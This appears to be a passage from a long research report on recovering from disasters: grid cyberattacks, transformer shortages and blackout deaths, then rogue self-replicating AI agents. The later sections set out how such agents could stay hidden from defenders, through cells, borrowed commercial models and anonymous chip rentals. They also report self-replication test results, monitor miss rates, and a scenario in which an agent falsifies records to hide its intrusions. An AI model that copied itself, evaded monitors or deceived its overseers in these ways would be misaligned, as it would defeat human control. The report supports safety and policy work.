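| Event | Cause | Who was affected | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyberattack | 230,000 people | 1 to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cyberattack | Part of the city | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Cyberattack | Organisations in at least 65 countries | Ten days to two months at Maersk |
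| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Cyberattack | Fuel customers in the eastern United States | 5 days |
| North-eastern United States and Canada, August 2003 | Accident | 50 million people | About 29 hours |
| Texas, February 2021 | Winter storm | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to about four days |
| Louisiana, August 2021 | Hurricane Ida | More than a million households | Over a week, and over two weeks for nearly half |
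| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Accident | Nearly everyone on the mainland | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

Storm damage takes longer to repair because it is spread across many places. Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of points to repair, according to War on the Rocks, and crews sometimes had to clear debris before they could reach them.

A string of failures in November 2026 grounded flights, delayed bank payments and knocked out email for millions of Americans. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), officials blamed technical faults for most of the disruption, but the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

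Russia's war against Ukraine allows a more direct comparison of cyberattacks and missiles. In April 2022 Russian hackers tried to cut power to about two million people, using software that would also have slowed repairs, but Ukraine stopped them. That November, Russian missiles left 4.5 million people without power. Johansmeyer takes this as evidence that a state that wants to keep a country without power will do better with explosives. The April attempt also shows that attackers have noticed how quickly people recover and are trying to slow them down.

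Johansmeyer makes a similar case about money. *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each of which cost at least $800 million and affected many victims. Together they cost about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. About 82% of the cyber losses came from attacks before 2005, which he attributes partly to better security since then. In his *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, losses from attacks by governments total only $40 billion over 26 years.

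CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* reaches the same conclusion, citing 25 years without a catastrophic cyberattack. It adds that planners before the Second World War expected bombing to break civilian morale and industrial production, but factories resumed production and people grew more determined to resist.

The loss figures are rough. Many come from popular articles about the worst computer viruses, and estimates for one worm, MyDoom, range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion. Johansmeyer admits to "loosely ring-fenced guesswork" about another. But he thinks the figures are more likely to be too high than too low, and even if they were far off, the losses would still be much too small to threaten civilisation.

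We can be less sure how much the record applies to worse attacks. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and Cambridge University imagined one that left 93 million Americans without power and cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer finds this hard to believe, because the 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. However, the Lloyd's scenario included damage to 50 generators, which left some places without power for weeks, and costs may rise steeply once food spoils and businesses fail. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* says estimates for extreme attacks can vary tenfold depending on what the analyst assumes about recovery.

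### Restarting a grid from nothing

A large power station needs electricity to start, because its pumps, fans and control systems have to be running before it can generate any. It normally takes this electricity from the grid. If the whole grid is down, operators need a black start, in which a few plants start without outside power. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator can supply enough power to open the gates and let water through the turbines.

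Operators then use the first plant to send power to a larger one, and connect a few neighbourhoods so that the larger plant has something to supply. They add more plants and customers in small steps, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If they connect too many customers at once, protective equipment disconnects the plants and that part of the grid goes dark again. They can't take too long either, because the batteries that run the switches and communications at many substations last only hours.

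Spain and Portugal had to do much of this in April 2025, after a surge in voltage brought down both grids. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. France and Morocco helped Spain by sending electricity across the border. A country whose neighbours had also lost power would have to rely on its own plants.

Texas came close to needing a black start in February 2021. A winter storm froze power stations and gas supplies, and operators cut off millions of customers to stop demand from overwhelming the remaining supply. The grid was within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of total collapse. Officials said a collapse could have left people without power for weeks or months. Most of the generators that Texas kept for a black start had trouble in the same freeze, so the storm could have both brought down the grid and delayed its restart.

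### Why transformers set the limit

A black start works only if the equipment is intact. Large transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, and lower it again near the customer. They are among the hardest parts to replace because they can weigh hundreds of tonnes and manufacturers usually build them to order.

Buyers in the United States waited about six months for a transformer in 2022 and now wait more than two years, according to a Johns Hopkins University study described in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports that the average wait in mid-2025 was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine reported that some high-capacity units take as long as four years. A broker, who has an obvious interest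 in saying so, told POWER Magazine that there was no real shortage. Even he estimated 12 to 14 months to deliver a standard unit, provided utilities were willing to buy from less familiar suppliers.

Much of a two-year wait for a transformer is spent in a queue. After an attack, a government could move damaged substations to the front, and utilities could share spares or borrow transformers from less important sites. This would help a great deal if ten transformers had failed, but much less if several hundred had, because the damaged substations would be queuing behind one another.

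To see how the numbers interact, suppose that a country replaces its damaged transformers from spares first and then from new deliveries. The time it needs is roughly

months to restore = (damaged units − spares) ÷ new units per month

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Damaged units | Spares | New units per month | Months to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 4 | 10 |
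| 100 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 80 |
| 400 | 20 | 4 | 95 |

In the first case, the country could halve the time either by storing 40 more spares before the attack or by doubling deliveries. The estimate covers the time until the last replacement. Most people would have power much sooner, because engineers would start with the sites that served the most customers and route electricity around the others.

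The monthly supply of transformers is the most worrying number, because the attack could reduce it. A factory can't build transformers without power, and it also needs parts from other firms. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer. Only one American mill makes the special steel for the core. If deliveries fell to zero, the damage would last at least until they resumed.

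A single country would be unlikely to reach zero, because it could buy transformers from abroad. Imports supply about 80% of large high-voltage units in the United States, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. Relying on imports is a weakness if the supplier is also the attacker, or if other countries need the same equipment. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect the United States to be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030 if demand stays high, and about 25% short if trade is also disrupted. New factories should help, including a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia that should open by 2028 and will be the country's largest for big transformers.

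After a worldwide outage, no country could get replacement transformers from abroad. But people could restart a hydroelectric plant and send its first electricity to a transformer factory and its suppliers, which would allow some deliveries, though slowly. Attackers would first have to cause an extraordinary amount of physical damage, and no known cyberattack has destroyed even one large transformer.

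### How many people would die in a year without power

Even a short blackout can kill people. Researchers attribute about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003. The official death toll from the 2021 Texas winter storm was 246, and some estimates are several times higher.

Puerto Rico is the closest modern example of a year-long outage. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of its grid in September 2017. Only a little over half of customers had power at the end of December, and the last ones waited about 11 months. A study for the government estimated 2,975 extra deaths in the first six months, or about one person in 1,100. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. That is probably too low for a national outage, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, although the figure also includes deaths from the hurricane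 itself.

Campaigners for stronger grids often cite a much larger and better-known estimate, that 90% of Americans, or about 300 million people, would die if the power were out for a year. The claim goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing about electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that could damage electrical equipment over a wide area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel in which such an attack killed most of the country, and asked if this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the subject, said it was in the correct range. He reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, could probably live in a basically rural economy.

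Critics object that this is a guess about how many people the land could support without modern technology, and that nobody modelled an outage to reach it. It leaves out repairs during the year, help from other countries, and places that keep their power. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power industry, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out a region but would probably damage few large transformers. Graham was right, though, that modern cities can't feed themselves, and their water pressure fails within days if the pumps stop.

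There is better research on food. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in 2024 how far harvests would fall if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure, and with it the supply of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. They found that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers could still ration their stocks, and by 35% to 48% once those ran out. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%, but most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer of these products.

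People directly eat only a little over half of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest goes to animals or fuel. Even after a 48% fall in yields, there might be just enough food for everyone if people ate nearly all of the crops themselves. But governments and traders would have to move the grain from farms to cities without much fuel, so many people could starve even if farms grew enough food. The death toll would depend mainly on how well they did this, and Moersdorf and colleagues estimated yields but not deaths.

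Recovery would be easier if people stayed calm. Johansmeyer counts only 22 cases of civil unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, though other researchers have counted around 200. New Yorkers mostly helped one another during the 2003 blackout, but a 25-hour blackout in 1977 led to riots that may have caused 80% of the economic damage. None of these cases shows how people would behave in the third month of an outage, with little food left.

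Even if the 90% figure were right and applied to every country, about 800 million people would survive, and Rodriguez thinks extinction would be very unlikely with that many left. Unlike the survivors of a pandemic, they could meet without fear of infection, and they would have lost fewer specialists in the first weeks.

### What AI changes

Johansmeyer's record mostly covers attacks by people, and AI has become much better at hacking in the past year. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. In April the best result had been against a small, weakly defended network. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack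 a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Criminals and spies are already using AI tools. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Skinner describes these campaigns mainly as attempts to break into systems and steal data, which falls far short of wrecking a power grid.

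AI could allow many more attacks at once, even if it made no single attack harder to reverse. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid hit three regional companies. If AI let attackers hit 300, the damage to each company might be similar, but there would not be enough experts to repair them all. AI could also help with the repairs, as long as the defenders' computers and data centres still had power.

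The PHP emergency in October 2026 was an early test of whether defenders can keep up. About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 another team, with help from AI, found that attackers could use two flaws to take over web servers, as Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*.

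PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, four days after the first attempted attacks. Large numbers of attempts followed soon after the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). Many system owners first had to find out whether they used PHP and where to get the right update (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). By 27 October, the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed that some attacks had succeeded, but researchers had not seen the mass break-ins they feared (Alspach, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, 2026).

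A simple calculation shows what decides such a race. Suppose that each day owners fix a fraction *r* of the servers that are still vulnerable, and attackers break into a fraction *a* of them. The share that attackers eventually reach is about

*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

Suppose attackers break into 1% of the secure servers each day and defenders repair 20% of the compromised ones. The compromised share then levels off at about 5%. If AI raises the break-in rate to 20%, the share rises to half, but if AI doubles both rates, it stays at 5%. Defenders can therefore keep the share from growing if AI speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up attacks. That may be difficult for a small water company, which has to check that its pumps will still work before it installs an update.

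### Responding before anyone knows who attacked

Repairs also depend on what leaders decide in the first days, when they may not know who is responsible for the attack. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. About 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers.

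The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, power and water. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

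In the first round, the participants wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They could hardly ask for China's help while mobilising against it, so if they had wrongly blamed China, they could have lost the partner they needed most.

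They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they also did not know which systems those were, whether the government could reach the companies that ran them, or how much harm a shutdown would do. Fear of a second attack pushed them towards more drastic measures. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second round.

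The scenario was fictional, and its designers chose how far the agents had spread, so the exercise is no evidence that such an attack could happen. It is better evidence of how experienced people might behave during one. A mistaken war would be especially hard to recover from, because missiles destroy the equipment that a cyberattack usually leaves intact.

The participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have entered. Crews could also start restoring power and water without knowing who the attackers were, though they would need to know whether the attackers still had access to the system.

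## Could AI agents that copy themselves be found and removed?

After an ordinary cyberattack, engineers have to make sure the attackers have gone before they can trust their systems again. That would be much harder if the attackers were rogue agents with copies on thousands of machines in many countries. It may well be impossible to remove every copy, which is why some people think replication is a point of no return. But people could still keep control if they kept the number of copies small.

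### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent that runs by itself needs the model's weights, computers powerful enough to run them, a way to pay for or steal access to those computers, and a network connection. A copy that loses any of these can do little until it recovers what it lost.

Better models usually need more computing power. Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran a small model on a single data-centre chip for its paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A leading model's weights might take up 5 terabytes. A typical AI server with eight chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so an agent running on that model would need at least eight servers. At an assumed price of $20 an hour each, they would cost about $1.4 million a year, though they could run many agents at once.

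Each need gives somebody a chance to stop the agent:

| What the agent needs | Who could cut it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | AI companies, by preventing thefts and leaks | Nobody can recall weights that a company has published |
| Computers | Cloud companies and the owners of hacked machines | They have to notice the agent first |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and customers | The agent may steal computing power instead of buying it |
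| Network connections | Internet providers | A copy that is cut off may restart later |

Defenders need to cut off only one of these to stop a copy, but they have to do it for every copy.

### How fast defenders would have to work

Suppose the number of agents grows by 50% a week when nobody interferes. After a week, 1,000 agents have become 1,500, so defenders must remove more than 500 of them, or more than a third, for the population to shrink. If the population grows by a fraction *g* each week, they must remove more than

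*g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

For a population that doubles every week, that is half. For one that grows by 10%, it is about 9%.

Near the threshold, a little more effort makes a large difference. The table starts with 10,000 agents and keeps the growth rate at 50%.

| Share removed each week | Weekly change | Agents after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% increase | about 35,600 |
| One third | None | 10,000 |
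| 40% | 10% fall | about 650 |
| 50% | 25% fall | about 6 |

The last few hundred agents would probably be harder to remove than the table implies. Defenders would catch the careless ones first, leaving those that hid well or ran in countries that refused to help. If this cut the removal rate from a half to a third, the population would stop shrinking well before it reached zero.

Eradication would also fail if new agents kept appearing, for instance because people kept starting them from published weights. Suppose the population grows by half each week through copying, defenders then remove half of the agents, and 100 new ones appear. The population settles at 400, because 400 agents grow to 600, defenders remove 300, and the newcomers bring the total back to 400. If defenders remove only 40% each week, the population settles at 1,000. If they remove a third, it keeps growing by 100 a week.

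A permanent population of 400 agents would be a nuisance, and perhaps an expensive one, but not a takeover. To take over, the agents would need a decisive strategic advantage over governments, companies and other AI systems, which would have vastly more computing power. If the first attempt to remove the agents failed, people could also study the ones they caught and get better at finding the rest.

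The agents' abilities matter as well as their number. Four hundred agents that had learned how to train a better model, or had gained control of weapons, could be more dangerous than 40,000 that sent fraudulent emails. Containment is therefore safe only while defenders improve at least as fast as the agents.

### How large could a rogue population grow?

Alignment researchers have argued in online forums about whether AI agents that copy themselves could be found and removed. Those who worry most expect agents to multiply if they earn more than their computing costs. They also doubt that anyone could stop agents from getting chips, because suitable ones are spread around the world and some rental companies ask customers few questions. One participant had recently rented 24 high-end chips without an identity check.

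Sceptics reply that a larger operation would be easier to detect, because it has to buy more computing, move more money and deal with more strangers. If each agent had a 1% chance each week of exposing its operation, defenders would have about a 10% chance of discovering an operation of 10 agents in any week and a 63% chance of discovering one of 100, and they would almost certainly discover one of 1,000.

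The agents could try to avoid this by working in separate cells, as insurgents and criminal hackers do. If 1,000 agents formed 100 cells of 10, defenders would expose about ten cells a week, and the rest could make up the loss by growing about 11%. This works only if catching one cell doesn't help defenders find others, but it might help them, because copies of the same model may hide in the same ways and make the same mistakes.

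The agents would also have to compete with far richer legitimate users, both for chips and for customers. Suppose a company's AI spends $1 on computing to do a job and charges $1.10. If a rogue agent had to pay 20% more for computing because it was hiding its identity, it would lose 10 cents on every job at that price. It could still make money from crime, or run on hacked computers for nothing, but then it would have victims with a reason to look for it. One sceptic conceded that the crimes would be hard to stop, but thought it would be easier to stop agents from spending the proceeds on computing. Others were less sure, since an agent renting a few servers might look much like any other customer.

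The two sides disagree less than this suggests. One researcher argued that people might be unable to shut down rogue agents of roughly human ability even if the whole world tried. But the researcher did not claim that such agents could get even 5% of the world's AI chips, and expected people to shut them out of most of the supply. The researcher also did not think that being able to survive would be enough for the agents to take over.

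A small population of rogue agents could still make other mistakes harder to correct. While AI companies keep improving their models, rogue agents with few chips should fall further behind. But if governments decided AI had become too dangerous and slowed its development, rogue agents could ignore the slowdown and might catch up. One participant guessed that powerful agents at large could make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Another replied that countries able to agree on a slowdown could probably also agree to deny rogue agents computing power. That seems plausible for new chips, because governments can supervise who makes and buys them, but less plausible for the many chips people already own.

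### Agents that borrow someone else's model

An agent can also run without having the weights. It may consist of instructions, a record of what it has done and software that sends requests to a commercial model over the internet. Such an agent can be copied by copying a few small files, which attracts much less attention than moving a whole model.

This arrangement makes the agent dependent on the company that runs the model. The company can close the agent's account and look for similar requests from other accounts. Only a few companies offer the most capable models, so together they could quickly disable a large population of agents.

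If one provider cut the agent off, it might switch to another, or to an openly available model on a computer it controlled, perhaps losing a few hours. If every provider cut it off, it would have to use whatever open model it could run, and no AI company could then switch it off.

This protection is weaker the closer open models come to matching commercial ones. Early in 2026, one researcher did not expect the first such agents to do much harm, because open models were still poor at long tasks. An agent that lost access to its commercial model would therefore have lost much of its ability. But open models have been improving, and a small one matched a recent commercial model in Palisade's tests.

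Even agents that can move between hosts may not last. They may change their own instructions as they spread, and most of these changes could make them worse at earning money or hiding. Many biological lineages die out, and agents could too if providers removed them faster than useful changes appeared.

### Palisade's tests of self-replication

In its tests, published in May 2026, Palisade told each model to break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software that let it act as an agent. Nobody helped the model after that. Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments, and these were the success rates on the first target computer, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

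| Model doing the copying | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | not given | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | not given | 33% |

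The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Some models often refused, such as GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. It started the smaller Qwen model on a rented machine in Canada, and the model copied itself to the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade then stopped it. One completed chain doesn't show how often chains succeed. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each stage, the larger model would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries, though an agent free to keep trying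 would succeed much more often.

The main objection is that the target computers were easy to break into. Palisade acknowledges that each had one deliberate flaw and no other defences. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test systems to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. At one gigabit per second, each transfer would take about 13 minutes.

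If each copy tried to copy itself once a day and succeeded 19% of the time, defenders would have to remove about 16% of all copies daily to stop their number from growing. If better-protected computers cut the success rate to 1%, removing 1% a day would be enough.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is more pessimistic. He told the Guardian that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The objection that the tests used easy targets has weakened since then, because two OpenAI models have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. But nobody was defending that network either, so neither set of tests measured how long a copy would survive once people were looking for it. Survival time is the most important measure for removal, and no published test has measured it well.

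### METR's assessment of the leading companies

Palisade tested whether models could copy themselves when told to. Whether they would do so without being told, and whether anyone would stop them, depends partly on how AI companies use and monitor the models they keep for their own staff. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, studied this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company monitored them.

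METR asked whether agents at these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to begin a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps running on its own without anyone's permission or knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for small deployments, which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as "minimal", but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents would therefore have struggled to withstand a determined effort to remove them.

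METR judged what agents could plausibly have done between mid-February and mid-March 2026. It did not find a rogue deployment, and its report doesn't estimate how likely one was. METR expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its conclusion is therefore most useful as a description of early 2026, before the models that have since done so well at hacking.

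The companies had considerable influence over what the public learned. They could withdraw without anyone being told, and they could remove or anonymise their private information. METR marked only the removals it thought important to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor central. But the companies could not veto the final report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements and stands by its conclusions.

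An agent inside an AI company might not need to escape to do serious harm. Its developer may already have given it access to powerful computers and valuable code, which it would lose by leaving. An escaped agent's poor chance of survival is therefore less reassuring about agents that stay inside the company.

### RAND's last resorts

If agents escaped and spread around the world, people might consider much more drastic measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumes the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre.

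One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power grids on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Many computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold. Nobody could find out how much damage the explosions would do without trying them.

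The pulse would also destroy electronics that people needed to fight the AI. Vermeer argues that it would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduced people's ability to respond, which would be hard to know if the AI had backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. He concludes that a pulse may not be viable.

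Shutting down the internet would avoid the nuclear risk, but it would interrupt banking, transport and many other essential services. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Method | Main obstacles |
|---|---|
| Have the largest network companies stop directing traffic to one another | Most are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes |
| Switch off the central directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Many networks keep their own copies for a day or so, and an AI could use the numerical addresses |
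| Physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables between continents | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links |

He thinks the second method might be the most practical, because nine of the directory's twelve operators are based in the United States and the others are in friendly countries. But the directory exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it might inconvenience people more than the AI.

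These methods would not remove any copies, but they might slow the spread, which would make removal easier. During a shutdown, defenders would have to organise removal without the internet, so it would help only if it hindered the agents more than the defenders. If a shutdown cut weekly growth from 50% to 5%, defenders would need to remove only about 5% of agents a week, instead of a third, to stop the population growing. But if their weekly removal rate also fell from 40% to 4%, a population that had been shrinking would start to grow again, although slowly.

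The remaining option is to use AI against AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would hack into computers, adapt to each new system and use up processing power to keep it from the rogue AI, and "hunter/killer" systems that would find and delete the rogue AI. Of the three options, this is the only one that aims to eradicate the AI without destroying the hardware people use. Vermeer considers it more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative.

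An AI built to hunt a rogue AI from machine to machine would need hacking skills and considerable independence, which could make it dangerous too. If its designers restricted it tightly, it might lose to the unrestricted rogue AI, but if they didn't, it could go rogue itself. If they gave it an off switch, the rogue AI might learn to use it to shut the hunter down. The hunter's one large advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal.

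Vermeer suggests layering such measures and saving the pulse for last, but he doubts that even this would be enough. He thinks the lack of good options makes prevention more important. His pessimism is about an extreme opponent that can survive without people to maintain its machines and threaten humanity on a large scale. It applies much less to the weaker agents that METR and Palisade studied, which defenders could attack one machine or one account at a time.

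### Shutdown systems in late 2026

An agent is much easier to stop while it is still on its developer's computers. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems.

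Half an hour should be fast enough for agents like those in Palisade's chain, which took nearly an hour to make each copy. It may be too slow for better agents, and it only helps if the monitor notices the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so they may have been harder to spot than typical misbehaviour. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed.

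MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, already sells businesses a shutdown system that can stop a single agent or every agent on a company's account by blocking the credentials they use. This should work well against agents that need those credentials, but it can't do much about a copy on someone else's computer.

Stopping an escaped agent may require several shutdowns at once. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that different organisations control the chips, data centres, networks and models, and that each can act narrowly or broadly. A network company, for example, can block one address or thousands. Before officials order a measure, they have to work out where the agent is running, which option would stop it with the least disruption, and who can carry it out. They also need a way to check that it worked.

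*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut off the electricity to rogue AI agents fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even with a court order, they would have to find the right building, and its own generators and batteries might keep it running. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

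They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a firm adapts a licensed AI model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent gets into the systems of several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false records to hide this. The model's developer can't switch off the adapted version because it doesn't control that version or the computers running it. A power cut might work, unless the agent could set itself up elsewhere before anyone noticed and obtained an order.

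Politicians have mostly focused on who should be able to order a shutdown. In July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a model took a risky action its developer had not intended (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). By late November, Lieu hoped to pass the shutdown powers before the new Congress met (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

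California is at an earlier stage. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider a kill switch, but his order did not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The idea was in a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

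These proposals would help most when the developer still controls the computers. An order to OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop a stolen copy running on a server in another country. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) writes that even the basic terms are unclear, including what a switch would turn off and when officials could justify using it. In 2025, RAND found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, officials could lose days arguing about whether they were facing an emergency. If the agent population were growing by 50% a week, a week's delay would leave them with half again as many agents to find.

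A more ambitious proposal is to build the switch into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, like the robots Gruetzemacher proposes. A rogue agent's chip would stop working when the authorisation lapsed, even if nobody had found the agent. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to tamper with, and countries would have to agree to put them in every advanced chip. Rogue agents could still use older chips without the feature, which would keep working for years.

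## Could one disaster remove the means of recovering from another?

Network companies, data centre staff and governments could need months to remove rogue agents from thousands of machines. The people doing this work would need electricity, good health and communications they could trust. Recovering from a pandemic or a blackout requires much the same. If two survivable disasters struck together, one might take away what people needed to recover from the other, and the combination could be unrecoverable.

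### What each recovery depends on

| Recovering from | What people need | How another disaster could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | Laboratories, vaccine factories, refrigeration, deliveries | A blackout stops laboratories and spoils vaccines, and rogue agents could disrupt deliveries or falsify health data |
| An attack on the power grid | Healthy crews, working telephones, spare parts | A pandemic keeps crews at home, and rogue agents could break into repaired systems again |
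| The spread of rogue agents | Specialists, trusted networks, governments able to coordinate | A pandemic leaves fewer specialists at work, and a blackout cuts them off from one another |

Health and electricity depend on each other. When COVID-19 reached New York in 2020, the state's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live at work for weeks, because few other people could do their jobs. In February 2021, the Texas blackout cut power to a building in Houston where the county stored COVID-19 vaccine. The backup generator failed too, and staff rushed to use more than 8,000 doses before they spoiled.

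The effects can also reach distant places. Factories in Puerto Rico made many of the small bags of saline that American hospitals use to give drugs. After Hurricane Maria cut off the factories' power in 2017, hospitals on the mainland ran short of the bags during an unusually bad flu season.

Electricity and communications depend on each other in the same way, but pandemics and rogue agents are less closely linked. Few people can analyse an AI system, and most of them work for private companies. An epidemic could keep many of them from working. But rogue agents would not make anyone ill, and health workers could do much of their job with telephones and paper records.

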